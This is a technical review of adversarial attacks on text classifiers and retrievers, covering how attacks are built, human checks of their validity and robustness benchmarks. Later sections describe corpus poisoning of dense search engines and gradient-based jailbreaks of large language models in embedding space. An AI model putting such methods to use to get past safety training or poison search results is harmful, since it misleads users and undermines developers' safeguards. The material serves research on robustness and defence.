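The researchers also offer an explanation for the drop in question answering. Most of the wrong human answers did not match the fake answer the attack had planted. Some came from tied votes, which the researchers settled at random. When they settled every tie in favour of the answer closest to the truth, the score for T3(Word) rose from 82.9 to 89.2.

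This is a reasonable point, but it doesn't remove the problem. The same rule would presumably also raise the score on the original paragraphs, and the paper reports no such figure. Ties can also reflect confusion, since a strange sentence at the end of a paragraph may have split the vote. The paper's other explanation is that the attacked texts are about 12 tokens longer, which seems a small burden for a reader. Of the two explanations, only the extra length might account for the larger drop on sentiment.

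In a separate test, 28 workers compared 600 pairs of attacked texts, one from each version of T3, and chose the better-written one. They preferred T3(Sent) in 66% of the review pairs and 70% of the question pairs. This supports the claim that the tree helps more when the attack changes a single vector. The test did not compare either version with ordinary prose, and the researchers did not ask anyone whether a sentence looked out of place.

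### Is an ungrammatical sentence a fair test?

Many of the added sentences make no sense. When the question was what Tesla did to his feet at night, T3(Word) added "She did for her ft in evening Donald Trump", and the model answered "Donald Trump". When the question was when a museum received a costume collection, T3(Word) added "It chronologically receive a rightful year seasonally shanksville at 2010".

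There is a good case for counting these as real failures, because the paragraph still contains the right answer and a person would ignore the nonsense. Web pages contain plenty of broken text, and a system that reads them shouldn't answer "Donald Trump" to a question about what a man did to his feet.

If the added text can be nonsense, Jia and Liang's AddAny causes more errors than T3(Word). It adds ten words without regard for grammar, starting with random common words and repeatedly swapping one of them for whichever candidate hurts the model most. The search uses the model's output probabilities and no gradients. AddAny cut BiDAF's F1 score from 75.5 to 4.8, whereas T3(Word) left Wang and colleagues' BiDAF at 17.6. But AddAny needs thousands of queries per question and, unlike T3(Word), can't choose which wrong answer the model gives. T3(Sent) also causes fewer errors than sentences that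 people have corrected.

Nonsense is also easier to filter out. Wang and colleagues suggest that a language model such as GPT-2 could detect their sentences. They did not test this, so it isn't clear how many attacks would get past such a filter.

### What happens when the rules are stricter

Other attacks on text also have trouble with validity. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) proposes four conditions that an altered text may have to meet, depending on the attacker's purpose: it should keep the meaning, introduce no grammatical errors, stay close to the original spelling, and not make a reader suspect tampering. Changing Shakespeare's "summer's day" to "winter's day" fails to keep the meaning, while "Am I gonna compare thee" fails only because a reader would suspect tampering.

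They applied these conditions to TextFooler and to Alzantot and colleagues' attack, both of which replace words with supposed synonyms. They asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, rather than whether the two texts were similar. They wanted an average of at least 4 ("agree"), but TextFooler scored 3.28 and the other attack 2.70. In one case, TextFooler had changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A grammar checker found new errors in half of TextFooler's texts.

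Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler stricter. They raised the required similarity between each word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of 0.98 between the encoded sentences, and rejected any change that added a grammatical error. The ratings for meaning rose to about 4, but the success rate collapsed:

| Dataset | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
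| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI sentence pairs | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The limit on word similarity lowered the success rate most. Removing it brought success on Yelp back up to 74.6%, while removing the grammar check made almost no difference.

These figures don't apply directly to T3, which leaves the original text unchanged and so can't damage its meaning in the same way. But Morris and colleagues found that TextFooler had seemed better than the older attack only because its rules were looser. When both attacks followed the same rules, the older one succeeded more often. The rules also differed in the Yelp experiments, where TextFooler was limited to synonyms while T3(Word) could use any word in its decoder's vocabulary. The gap between 4.2% and 49.9% may therefore reflect the rules as much as the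 quality of the search.

Automatic checks on meaning can fail as well. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, notes that an attack may fool the similarity measure rather than the classifier. One such measure accepted "Two women are standing down" as a version of "Two men are sitting down". The classifier correctly changed its answer, but an automatic evaluation would have counted the change as a mistake. Morris tested two common similarity measures by attacking them with antonyms and found that one, BERTScore, was almost useless as a safeguard.

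### T3 under human inspection

The most thorough check on T3 is *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a later paper with the same first author. It built a benchmark from 14 kinds of attack on five language tasks, including sentiment and several tests of whether one sentence follows from another. T3 was one of the attacks, but here it changed a sentence's root vector and replaced the original sentence with the result, so the original was no longer there to preserve the meaning.

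They also fixed the constant c at 10,000 and κ at 0. With c that large, a move of length 1 in the latent space lowers the objective if it reduces the margin by more than 0.0001, so the distance term does almost nothing to keep the sentence near its seed.

The examples had to pass several filters. An example built to fool one of three models, based on BERT and RoBERTa, had to fool the other two as well. It also had to stay close to the original, which for T3 meant having one of the highest BERTScores, and at least four of five crowdworkers had to give it the original label.

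| Task | T3's success before filtering | After filtering | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment (SST-2) | 97.7% | 10.5% | 89.3% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 91.2% | 3.4% | 96.3% |
| Sentence pairs (RTE) | 92.4% | 7.1% | 92.3% |
| Question and sentence (QNLI) | 96.4% | 7.6% | 92.2% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 48.2% | 1.5% | 97.0% |

Before filtering, T3 had the highest success rate of the automatic attacks on four of the five tasks. After filtering, it still had the highest rate on SST-2 and QNLI. One of the sentences that passed the filter only changes "has" to "had" in the statement that Steve Jobs "has never really let this idea go". The models then classified the sentence as implying that Jobs never held onto an idea for long.

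The detailed figures don't support the abstract's claim that around 90% of the examples either change the meaning or mislead people. They cover only the word-level attacks, not T3, but they show that most rejections happened before anyone read the text. For film reviews, on average, 62% of the examples were rejected because they didn't fool the other models, and another 16% because they changed too many words. People read the remaining 22% and rejected about half. On the other tasks, they rejected between 58% and 71% of what they read. An example that doesn't fool other models may still be valid against the model it was built for, so the share of invalid examples is probably well below 90%, though still high.

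Even the T3 examples that survived were not always clear. On film reviews, a randomly chosen worker agreed with the majority only 78% of the time. Every surviving example needed at least four votes out of five, so this is about as low as the figure could be. It suggests that one worker disagreed on most of them.

### How newer models do

The models of 2021 scored badly on the finished benchmark. The large version of BERT averaged 33.7, compared with 85.8 on the ordinary versions of the same tasks, and the best model, DeBERTa, averaged 60.9. Wang, Xu and colleagues had kept only attacks that fooled models based on BERT and RoBERTa, so closely related models were likely to score low. ELECTRA was trained differently, so its fall from 93.2 to 41.7 is better evidence of a shared weakness.

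Later scores are patchy. Wizwand's leaderboard *Adversarial Robustness on AdvGLUE (test)* lists results from February 2026 for two small open models after further training. The best version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B scored 76.7, and the best version of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B scored 50.3, below DeBERTa's 2021 score. The site gives little detail about the tests, so these numbers may not be strictly comparable with the original ones.

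A broader study, *Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2026), tested successive versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen on altered instructions and altered questions, and also found uneven progress. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more robust overall, but one version of GPT-3.5 did worse at classification than the versions immediately before and after it. Larger models were not reliably more robust than smaller ones. All of these models are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026.

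Newer tests no longer seem to include T3. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) uses AdvGLUE++, the successor to AdvGLUE, to test whether compressing a language model makes it easier to fool. It names TextBugger, TextFooler and SememePSO as the benchmark's source attacks, all of which replace or misspell individual words.

A high score on any of these benchmarks is also weaker evidence of robustness than it may seem, because the examples are fixed and the attackers built them against other models. Resisting these examples is much easier for a new model than resisting an attack that uses the new model's own gradients.

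## Can the same objective be optimised without a sentence autoencoder?

T3 relies on its decoder to keep the new words grammatical and close to the seed. Three later attacks control the wording without a sentence autoencoder. One limits each word to a short list of replacements. Another adds penalties for odd wording and changed meaning. The third generates the words with a masked language model, a network trained to fill in blanks.

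### SemAttack: a short list for each word

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *SemAttack*, go back to shifting word embeddings. (The first author also led the work on T3.) SemAttack adds a shift e* to the embeddings of a text and minimises

‖e*‖ + c · g(x′)

where g is Carlini and Wagner's margin loss and x′ is the altered text. After every gradient step, each position takes the permitted word whose embedding is nearest to the shifted vector.

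Seq2Sick also projects after every step, but onto the whole vocabulary, while SemAttack chooses from about 12 words on average. SemAttack also carries the shift over from one step to the next instead of restarting from the chosen word, so small steps can add up until a different word is nearest.

The permitted words come from three lists:

- The typo list contains misspellings that a reader can still understand, such as "fo0lish" for "foolish".
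- The knowledge list contains synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Because "use" can be a noun or a verb, SemAttack keeps only the synonyms with the most frequent part of speech. This rule ignores the sentence, so a word in its less common role may get only unsuitable synonyms.
- The contextual list comes from BERT, which gives a word a different vector in each sentence. Wang and colleagues took up to 100 Wikipedia sentences for each of 22,271 words and stored about 2.2 million vectors. For a word in a new text, SemAttack finds the 700 nearest stored vectors and keeps every word that occurs among them more than eight times.

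The contextual list can differ with a word's meaning. For "experienced", it includes "encountered" in "what I've experienced here" and "skilled" in "experienced sales rep". But the method has no explicit filter for antonyms, which can also be close neighbours.

The table shows how often SemAttack changed BERT's star rating of a Yelp review, with full access to the model.

| Permitted words | Average number per word | Any wrong rating | Target rating |
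|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 5.0 | 42.4% | 9.3% |
| WordNet synonyms | 2.4 | 84.6% | 69.3% |
| Contextual neighbours | 4.5 | 91.3% | 79.7% |
| All three | 11.9 | 97.6% | 93.8% |

With all three lists, the attack changed 4.3% of the words to get any wrong rating and 10.2% to get the target rating. On SNLI sentence pairs, the success rates were 92.6% and 72.6%.

The lists seem to do more than the distance term to preserve meaning. Wang and colleagues set c to 100 for reviews and 10,000 for SNLI. At 10,000, the value used in the later tests of T3, the distance term has almost no influence.

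The contextual list needs no dictionary, which makes the method easier to use in other languages. The Chinese WordNet provided only 0.27 replacements per token, and an attack limited to those replacements changed the predicted topic of 15.6% of news headlines. An attack using contextual neighbours changed it for 95.0%.

### Do SemAttack's texts keep their meaning?

In one successful attack, changing "experienced" to "skilled" in a complaint about a shop's sales staff moved BERT's rating from the lowest to the highest. The meaning is the same, so the classifier clearly made a mistake.

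The human tests are encouraging but small. Annotators chose between the correct rating and the attacker's target for 50 original and 50 altered Yelp texts. They were right on 95.6% of the originals and 93.9% of the altered texts, a difference of less than one text in 50. However, the target was usually the opposite sentiment, so the choice was easy, and changing "terrible" to "disappointing" would not have affected it.

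Annotators also rated the language from 1 to 5. SemAttack averaged 3.52, and BERT-Attack, which replaces words with suggestions from a masked language model, averaged 3.51. The ratings varied far too much for this difference to matter, and the annotators did not rate the originals for comparison.

Human evaluators did not check the SNLI examples, although these needed checking more. The hypotheses average seven words, so changing 15.6% of the words means changing about one word per hypothesis, which can easily turn an entailment into a contradiction.

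The short lists also limit the attack when it has no access to the target model's weights. In one test, Wang and colleagues trained a copy of a BERT classifier on its output probabilities, attacked the copy and tried the resulting texts on the original. SemAttack produced a wrong rating for 67.5% of Yelp reviews, compared with 84.7% for TextFooler and 95.4% for BERT-Attack. They attribute the gap with BERT-Attack to its 48 candidates per word, some of which were antonyms. On an LSTM, SemAttack did better than both.

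SemAttack also reused SNLI texts built against BERT to attack DeBERTa, a much larger model, without querying it. SemAttack's typos fooled DeBERTa 90.5% of the time, more than either rival's texts. But the typos had fooled BERT itself on only 21.2% of pairs, so the 90.5% presumably excludes attacks that had already failed on BERT. With all three lists, SemAttack's rate against DeBERTa was 82.7%, slightly below both rivals.

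### A probability for every token

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles et al., 2021) optimises token probabilities instead of embeddings. Its attack, GBDA, assigns a number Θᵢⱼ to each vocabulary token j at each position i. A softmax over the numbers at one position gives the probabilities πᵢ, and drawing one token per position gives a sentence. GBDA optimises Θ to make the drawn sentences adversarial.

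All the numbers start at 0 except those for the original tokens, which start at 12 or 15. With a vocabulary of 30,000, a starting value of 12 gives the original token a probability of 84%, and 15 gives it 99%, so the search begins close to the original text.

Drawing a token is a hard choice, so it blocks the gradient. The Gumbel-softmax method gets around this in two steps. The first separates the randomness from Θ. For each token j at a position, draw a number uⱼ evenly between 0 and 1 and compute

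gⱼ = −log(−log uⱼ)

The token with the largest Θⱼ + gⱼ is then a draw from exactly the probabilities π. To see why, define a waiting time for each token:

tⱼ = exp(−(Θⱼ + gⱼ)) = (−log uⱼ) / exp(Θⱼ)

Since −log uⱼ follows the standard exponential distribution, tⱼ is the waiting time for an event that happens at rate exp(Θⱼ). The probability that event j happens first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, exp(Θⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Θₖ), which is πⱼ. The event with the shortest waiting time is the one with the largest Θⱼ + gⱼ.

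The second step replaces the largest value with a softmax at temperature T:

π̃ⱼ = exp((Θⱼ + gⱼ)/T) / Σₖ exp((Θₖ + gₖ)/T)

The noise does not depend on Θ, so gradients can pass through to Θ. The classifier receives the average of the token embeddings weighted by π̃, as in T3's relaxation. T3 adds no noise, so its search can settle on one blend that fools the classifier only as a blend. GBDA's blend changes with every draw, which should make it harder for the search to settle on such a blend.

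### Penalties in place of a decoder

GBDA minimises the average, over random draws, of

ℓ(π̃) + λ₁ · NLL(π̃) + λ₂ · (1 − R(x, π̃))

The first term is the untargeted margin loss:

ℓ = max( Z_y − max{Zₖ : k ≠ y} + κ, 0 )

where y is the correct class. It differs from Carlini and Wagner's version only by a constant, because it adds κ before cutting off at 0 instead of cutting off at −κ.

NLL, the negative log-likelihood, measures how poorly a language model predicts the text, and it replaces the decoder as the control on grammar. R is BERTScore, which uses context-dependent vectors to match each token of the original with the most similar token of the new text, then averages the similarities, giving rare tokens more weight. R replaces the distance term in Carlini and Wagner's sum.

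As an invented example, take the review "The service was quick" and allow only three words in the last position. One draw might look like this:

| | "quick" | "brisk" | "rushed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Θ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability π | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Noise g | −0.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Θ + g | 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| Share at T = 1 | 30% | 61% | 9% |
| Share at T = 0.1 | 0.1% | 99.9% | less than 0.1% |

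The noise makes "brisk" win this draw although "quick" is more probable. Suppose the correct class leads by 2 logits with "quick" and trails by 1 with "brisk" and by 4 with "rushed". With κ = 3 and λ₁ = 1, the terms are:

| | "quick" | "brisk" | "rushed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin loss | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| NLL | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 − R | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Total with λ₂ = 50 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Total with λ₂ = 20 | 8 | 6.4 | 6 |

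With the stronger similarity penalty, the best word is "brisk", which already changes the label. With the weaker penalty, the best word is "rushed", which changes the label by a larger margin but turns praise into a complaint.

With only three words, we can calculate the gradient exactly. At λ₂ = 50 the average total is 7.85, and the slope for each Θⱼ is πⱼ times the difference between that word's total and the average. The slopes are 0.10, −0.21 and 0.10, so one gradient step of size 1 raises the probability of "brisk" from 24% to 31%. A 30-token text with a vocabulary of 30,000 has 900,000 entries in Θ and too many possible sentences to list, so GBDA estimates the gradient from ten random draws per step.

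After 100 steps, the attack draws real sentences until one fools the classifier. Converting the chosen tokens to text and back can change them. For example, "jui" and "cy" spell "juicy", which the tokeniser may split into "juic" and "y". This affected about 2% of tokens and rarely undid the attack. Guo and colleagues measured success after this conversion.

### GBDA's results

With full access to the model, GBDA reduced BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 3.5% on AG News, a set of news stories sorted by topic, and from 93.0% to 1.8% on IMDB film reviews. On Yelp reviews, which BERT had to classify as positive or negative, accuracy fell from 97.3% to 4.4%. Results were similar for two other transformers, GPT-2 and XLM.

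Guo and colleagues also optimised Θ on GPT-2 and tried the resulting sentences on BERT. The table shows BERT's accuracy, with results for three discrete attacks on the same BERT classifiers. (BAE, like BERT-Attack, gets its replacements from a masked language model.)

| Dataset | No attack | GBDA from GPT-2 | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 95.1% | 8.8% | 10.6% | 12.6% | 13.0% |
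| Yelp | 97.3% | 2.6% | 5.1% | 6.6% | 12.0% |
| IMDB | 93.0% | 8.5% | 11.4% | 13.6% | 24.0% |
| MNLI, hypothesis changed | 84.6% | 2.3% | 7.9% | 9.6% | 25.4% |

GBDA could try up to 1,000 sentences on BERT for each text, so this is not transfer in the strict sense. If only one sentence in 200 fooled BERT, 1,000 draws would almost certainly include a success. But GBDA needed only BERT's predicted label, while the other attacks used its probabilities. GBDA also averaged fewer queries on AG News, with 107 compared to TextFooler's 357. BAE was the weakest attack, but its texts stayed closest to the originals on all four datasets, as measured by a network that compares whole sentences.

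The attack also worked with less knowledge of the target. When Guo and colleagues optimised on a GPT-2 classifier trained on Yelp and attacked a BERT classifier trained on IMDB, the BERT classifier's accuracy fell to 11.1%. In the opposite direction, accuracy fell to 26.1%.

In one news story, the fluency penalty made the altered text more readable but no more accurate. Without the penalty, the story became "Turkey a step closer to Uber Thecom Commission". With it, the headline stayed intact, but the European Commission became the "eurozone Union" and its talks with Turkey became talks with Barcelona.

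The similarity penalty can miss a reversal of meaning. One MNLI hypothesis changed from "There is no assigned value for maximum pesticide concentration in water" to "There is varying assigned value", and BERT's prediction went from contradiction to entailment. The premise refers to official limits "where available", so the new prediction may well be right. BERTScore averages over all tokens, so changing one word has little effect on the score. Morris had already found that BERTScore was almost useless for catching antonyms.

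In one test, people had ten seconds to pick out the altered text from a pair. They succeeded 76% of the time with GBDA and 78% with BAE, compared with 50% for guessing. If people guessed whenever they were unsure, they recognised GBDA's text outright about half the time. The test did not measure whether the label was still correct for the altered text.

### Letting BERT write the words back

T-PGD, the attack in *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), shifts embeddings, as SemAttack does, but has a language model choose the words. It uses the output layer that BERT learned when it was trained to fill in blanks. This layer can recover the input words with high accuracy from the vectors of one of BERT's middle layers, even after BERT has been further trained as a classifier.

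1. Replace one random word of the text with a blank, and add a little random noise to the embeddings.
2. Run the shifted embeddings through the first layers of a BERT classifier that the attacker has trained.
3. Pass the resulting vectors to the fill-in-the-blank layer, which picks the top word at each position.
4. If the new text is more similar to the original than any earlier attempt, try it on the target. Accept it if it changes the label, is similar enough overall and contains no antonym of a replaced word.
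5. Otherwise, run the same vectors through the remaining layers, compute the loss, adjust the shift and repeat from step 2.

The gradient never has to pass through a choice of words, because the loss is computed from the vectors and decoding happens separately. But the classifier in step 5 doesn't receive the decoded text, so a higher loss doesn't guarantee that the words will fool any classifier, and step 4 is needed to establish a success.

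By the middle layers, each word's vector also contains information about the words around it, so the output layer can produce words that fit together. SemAttack's nearest-word rule handles each position separately. GBDA also uses a language model, but only to score words in context. T-PGD therefore brings back a decoder, but one that takes a vector for every word instead of one for the whole sentence.

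T-PGD keeps less of Carlini and Wagner's objective. It raises the cross-entropy of the correct label instead of lowering a margin, and it limits the size of the shift instead of minimising it. It also subtracts a penalty for failing to reconstruct the original text. Removing that penalty raised the success rate against a BERT classifier on SST-2 film reviews from 97% to 100%, but it lowered the similarity score from 0.92 to 0.79 and made perplexity rise much more.

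A control with random shifts of the same size as the optimised ones still succeeded on 47.5% of reviews. The gradient clearly helps, but decoding a randomly shifted text is enough to change many labels. The similarity score was 0.79, so the new label was probably correct for some of those texts.

In a human test on SST-2, three people correctly labelled 92% of the original reviews but only 68% of those altered by T-PGD. They correctly labelled 48% of those altered by BERT-Attack, which is no better than chance. T-PGD preserves meaning better than BERT-Attack, but people made more errors on its reviews than its average similarity score of 0.92 would suggest.

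### Searching over real words

HotFlip and TextFooler never leave the space of real text. HotFlip, by Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), uses the gradient to estimate the effect of every possible swap at once. If J is the loss and e(a) is the embedding of word a, replacing a with b changes the loss by about

∇J · (e(b) − e(a))

HotFlip scores all the swaps with one forward and one backward pass. In the earlier toy example, where projection returned "good" and missed "fine", HotFlip would find "fine" immediately. Its estimate is exact there because the toy score is linear, but in a real network it becomes less reliable as the embeddings of the original word and its replacement get further apart. To combine several changes, HotFlip uses beam search, which keeps a few of the best partial solutions and extends each one.

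Ebrahimi and colleagues designed HotFlip mainly to change single characters, and these changes fooled a news classifier on more than 90% of stories. When replacing whole words, they required the new word to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech as the original, and they did not replace common function words. Under these constraints, and with at most two swaps, the attack succeeded on only 2% of film reviews. In one success, replacing "good" with "terrific" in a very negative review changed the label, although the new word is more positive.

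TextFooler, from Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, needs only the target's output probabilities:

1. Delete each word in turn and measure how much the classifier's confidence changes. This ranks the words by importance.
2. For the most important word, take up to 50 near neighbours from a set of word vectors built for finding synonyms.
3. Drop candidates with a different part of speech, and those that make the whole sentence too different.
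4. If any remaining candidate changes the label, use the one that keeps the sentence most similar and stop. Otherwise, use the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most and go on to the next word.

On IMDB, this reduced BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words, but it took an average of 1,134 queries per review.

### Does the gradient help?

Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022) provide the most useful comparison in *TextGrad*, where they ran many attacks on the same BERT classifiers. Their own attack combines SemAttack's short lists with GBDA's probabilities. One set of probabilities determines which positions to change, and another determines which candidate to use at each. TextGrad draws 20 real sentences at each step and averages their gradients. It uses the margin loss because this reaches zero as soon as the attack succeeds, so the search can then improve fluency.

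| Attack | Search | SST-2 | MNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | gradient estimates of single swaps | 56.1% | 54.4% | 49.3% |
| TextFooler | queries | 82.8% | 74.8% | 59.4% |
| BERT-Attack | queries | 86.4% | 88.8% | 62.4% |
| Greedy | queries, with TextGrad's candidates | 87.8% | 88.2% | 60.4% |
| GBDA | gradients through probabilities | 85.7% | 93.4% | 70.3% |
| TextGrad | gradients through probabilities | 93.5% | 94.1% | 74.5% |

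The figures are success rates. All the attacks except GBDA, which had no fixed limit, could change at most a quarter of the text. HotFlip, Greedy and TextGrad drew their candidates from the same source, so their success rates differ mostly because of how they search. HotFlip, which estimates the effect of each candidate, did much worse than Greedy, which tries the candidates, while TextGrad's repeated small updates did better.

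TextGrad's advantage depends on repeated attempts as well as gradients. It could restart up to ten times, and without the restarts and random sampling, its success rate fell to 78.3% on SST-2, 85.4% on MNLI and 54.2% on AG News, below Greedy's on all three datasets.

Other comparisons agree about HotFlip but not about GBDA. On the BERT classifier for Yelp star ratings, HotFlip reached the target rating for 24.0% of reviews, compared with SemAttack's 93.8%. In Yuan and colleagues' tests on SST-2, GBDA succeeded on 57.2% of reviews and T-PGD on 97.0%, with access only to the target's predicted labels. TextFooler, which also used the target's probabilities, succeeded on 85.4%. Each group was promoting its own attack, and none of them tested SemAttack, GBDA and T-PGD together.

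Human labels weaken the case for TextGrad. Hou and colleagues showed four annotators 100 successful attacks on SST-2 from TextGrad and 100 from BAE. The annotators gave the original label to only 43.5% of TextGrad's texts and 39.8% of BAE's. SST-2 has only two labels, so most of the successful attacks had changed the sentiment for human readers too. TextGrad's candidates came from a masked language model, and filters for antonyms and parts of speech did not prevent this.

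SemAttack scored far better in its own human test, at 93.9%, but its Yelp reviews averaged 135 words and the attack changed only about a tenth of the words. In a 17-word film review, the replaced word is often the one that expresses the opinion.

Recent evaluations mostly use discrete search. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, a 2025 defence benchmark, reports results for TextFooler and TextBugger. TextFooler succeeded on 91.0% of SST-2 reviews against an undefended model and on 42.5% against the best defence. *RTD-Guard* (2026), which detects attacks, is tested on TextFooler, a stricter version of TextFooler, BAE, and another synonym attack called PWWS. It leaves out sentence-level attacks, including Song and colleagues' triggers, because of their "low success rates and poor semantic similarity".

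*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) compares an evolutionary search called GAversary with two word-replacement attacks, BAE and A2T. On one dataset, GAversary lowered BERT's accuracy from 84.2% to 19.5%, while BAE lowered it to 36.5%. But GAversary also changed more of the words (20.7%, compared with 13.7% for BAE), which may explain some of the difference.

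## How do these attacks fare against search engines and large language models?

Dense retrieval is a common way to build a search engine. A neural network called the encoder turns every document into a vector in advance and each query into a vector when it arrives. The engine then ranks documents by how close their vectors are to the query's. An attacker has to target this ranking because the engine doesn't output a label. In *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, Li, Lupart and colleagues (2025) do this by adding junk documents that rank almost as well as real ones.

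Their attacker can add documents but can't edit those already in the collection, and doesn't know what people will search for. The attacker takes a real document and looks for a junk text with nearly the same vector but different words. If this works, the junk text should appear near the original in the search results whenever the original ranks highly, whatever the query.

Most attacks on text need to preserve the meaning, which is difficult, but this one is meant to destroy it. The junk document should look different to a person while its encoding stays the same, whereas the altered panda looked unchanged to a person but was classified as something else.

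### Decoding the search engine's own vectors

The encoder computes a vector of 768 numbers for each token that also reflects the surrounding words. The search engine ranks documents using only the vector of a marker at the start of the text, but Li and colleagues use all the vectors. They leave the encoder unchanged and train a second network, the reconstruction model, to recover the token at each position. In T3, the attacker had to train both an encoder and a decoder, whereas here the encoder comes from the target.

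The reconstruction model was trained on 8.8 million web passages. On Wikipedia passages it recovered between 97.8% and 99.2% of tokens, depending on which of six encoders produced the vectors, but it did worse on rare tokens. Recovering a text from one vector per token is much easier than from a single vector for the whole sentence.

A small perturbation network φ, trained from scratch for each document, then shifts the token vectors e. It minimises

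mean squared difference between φ(e) and e − min(CE, λ)

CE is the cross-entropy of the original tokens, which is high when the reconstruction model gives them low probabilities. The first term keeps the vectors where they are, and the second rewards shifts that decode into other words.

Without the cap λ, the cross-entropy term could grow without limit and outweigh the distance term. Li and colleagues tried different weights for the two terms, with poor results, and found that capping the cross-entropy at 5 made the search stable. Once the cross-entropy reaches the cap, only the distance term still affects the search, much as with κ in the margin loss, and raising λ changes more words.

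But λ gives a weaker guarantee than κ. The classifier picks the target class if it leads by any positive margin. A cross-entropy of 5 means that the original tokens have a typical probability of 0.7%, but this is presumably an average over the document. If half the tokens had a cross-entropy of 10 and the other half 0, the loss would reach the cap with half the words unchanged.

A more serious flaw is that the distance term compares vectors before decoding. The search engine re-encodes the decoded text, but the loss does not measure the resulting vector. A tiny shift that makes the reconstruction model pick the wrong words lowers the loss even if those words have a very different vector. The optimiser can therefore fool the attacker's own decoder instead of the search engine.

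### Mixed results against HotFlip

Li and colleagues attacked an encoder called SimLM, using up to 100 queries from each of six datasets. For each query, they added a junk version of the top-ranked document to the collection. They counted the attack as a success if the junk ranked above at least one relevant document. The table also shows how often it reached the top ten. The main baseline was HotFlip, which swaps tokens using gradient estimates. "Random" refers to text decoded from randomly shifted vectors.

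| Dataset | Relevant documents per query | Success: new attack | Success: HotFlip | Success: random | Top ten: new attack | Top ten: HotFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC DL 19 | 95.4 | 98.4% | 89.9% | 73.5% | 43.4% | 68.2% |
| TREC DL 20 | 66.8 | 95.7% | 77.8% | 67.9% | 50.0% | 61.7% |
| Touché-2020 | 19.0 | 98.6% | 66.6% | 40.8% | 42.2% | 44.9% |
| FiQA | 2.6 | 76.0% | 66.0% | 48.3% | 37.0% | 58.0% |
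| Quora | 1.6 | 4.3% | 14.0% | 0.3% | 32.0% | 52.7% |
| NQ | 1.2 | 41.7% | 55.7% | 6.3% | 49.0% | 77.3% |

The success rate depends heavily on how many relevant documents each query has. On TREC DL 19, a junk document succeeds if it outranks the lowest-ranked of about 95 relevant documents. Even random texts did so for 73.5% of queries, although they reached the top ten for only 2.3%, so the new attack's lead on this dataset is not very impressive. On NQ and Quora, where most queries have only one or two relevant documents, HotFlip succeeded more often than the new attack.

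HotFlip also reached the top ten more often on every dataset. This fits the flaw in the distance term. The original document ranked first, so a text with almost the same vector should usually rank close behind it. The new attack's documents missed the top ten at least half the time, which suggests that many of their vectors moved once the search engine encoded the actual words.

The new attack also produces more fluent text and runs faster. On TREC DL 19, its documents had an average perplexity of 189, compared with 6,033 for HotFlip's, and each took 120 seconds to build, compared with 512. (These times exclude training the reconstruction model, which an attacker has to do only once per encoder.) On Quora, a filter based on perplexity would easily catch HotFlip's documents but would not reliably distinguish the new attack's documents from real ones.

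Some of the supposed junk documents were still relevant. GPT-4o-mini classified a quarter of the new documents on TREC DL 19 as still expressing the same information as the originals, compared with 14% of HotFlip's. Human experts read 30 documents from each method and were more favourable to the attack, judging that 7% of the new ones and about 15% of HotFlip's kept the original information. A document that still answers the query deserves its high rank, so these cases are not failures of the search engine.

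The new documents also transferred better than HotFlip's to four other ranking models on most datasets. Li and colleagues suggest this is because the documents are more fluent. Another possible reason is that they kept more of the original wording on five of the six datasets. The method that transferred best replaced 30% of the words at random.

Finally, Li and colleagues used their attack to strengthen SimLM. They built 7,000 junk documents, trained SimLM to rank them below the real ones, and repeated the attack. The attack's success rate fell by an average of 7.9% in relative terms, which would take 98.4% down to about 91%. Ordinary search quality rose very slightly. The gain in robustness is small and was measured against the same attack that produced the training data, and they present it as preliminary.

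### Perturbations that nobody can type

Large language models also process text as embeddings, so researchers can attack them in the same continuous space. The usual goal is a jailbreak, a prompt that makes a model give a harmful answer its developers trained it to refuse. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) conclude that attacks that turn gradient-optimised vectors back into tokens are still unreliable, and that existing automated attacks are slow and expensive.

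Many researchers therefore leave out the decoding. They shift the embeddings of a prompt, or the hidden states that later layers compute from them, and let the model continue from the shifted vectors. This requires no decoder or projection, so the gradient passes through the whole calculation. A user who can only type text cannot carry out such an attack.

A successful perturbation of this kind may not correspond to any sentence that works, because the real words near the shifted vectors may all be harmless. A proof of safety would carry over to text, because a model that gave a safe answer at every point within some radius of a prompt would also do so for every real prompt inside that radius. In the earlier toy example, "good" and "fine" are 0.63 apart, so a proof for a radius of 0.1 around "good" would cover no other word. A radius of 0.7 would include "fine", but the model would then also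 have to be safe at countless points that match no real word. Neither radius would cover a prompt with an extra sentence, because the perturbation changes the existing vectors without adding any.

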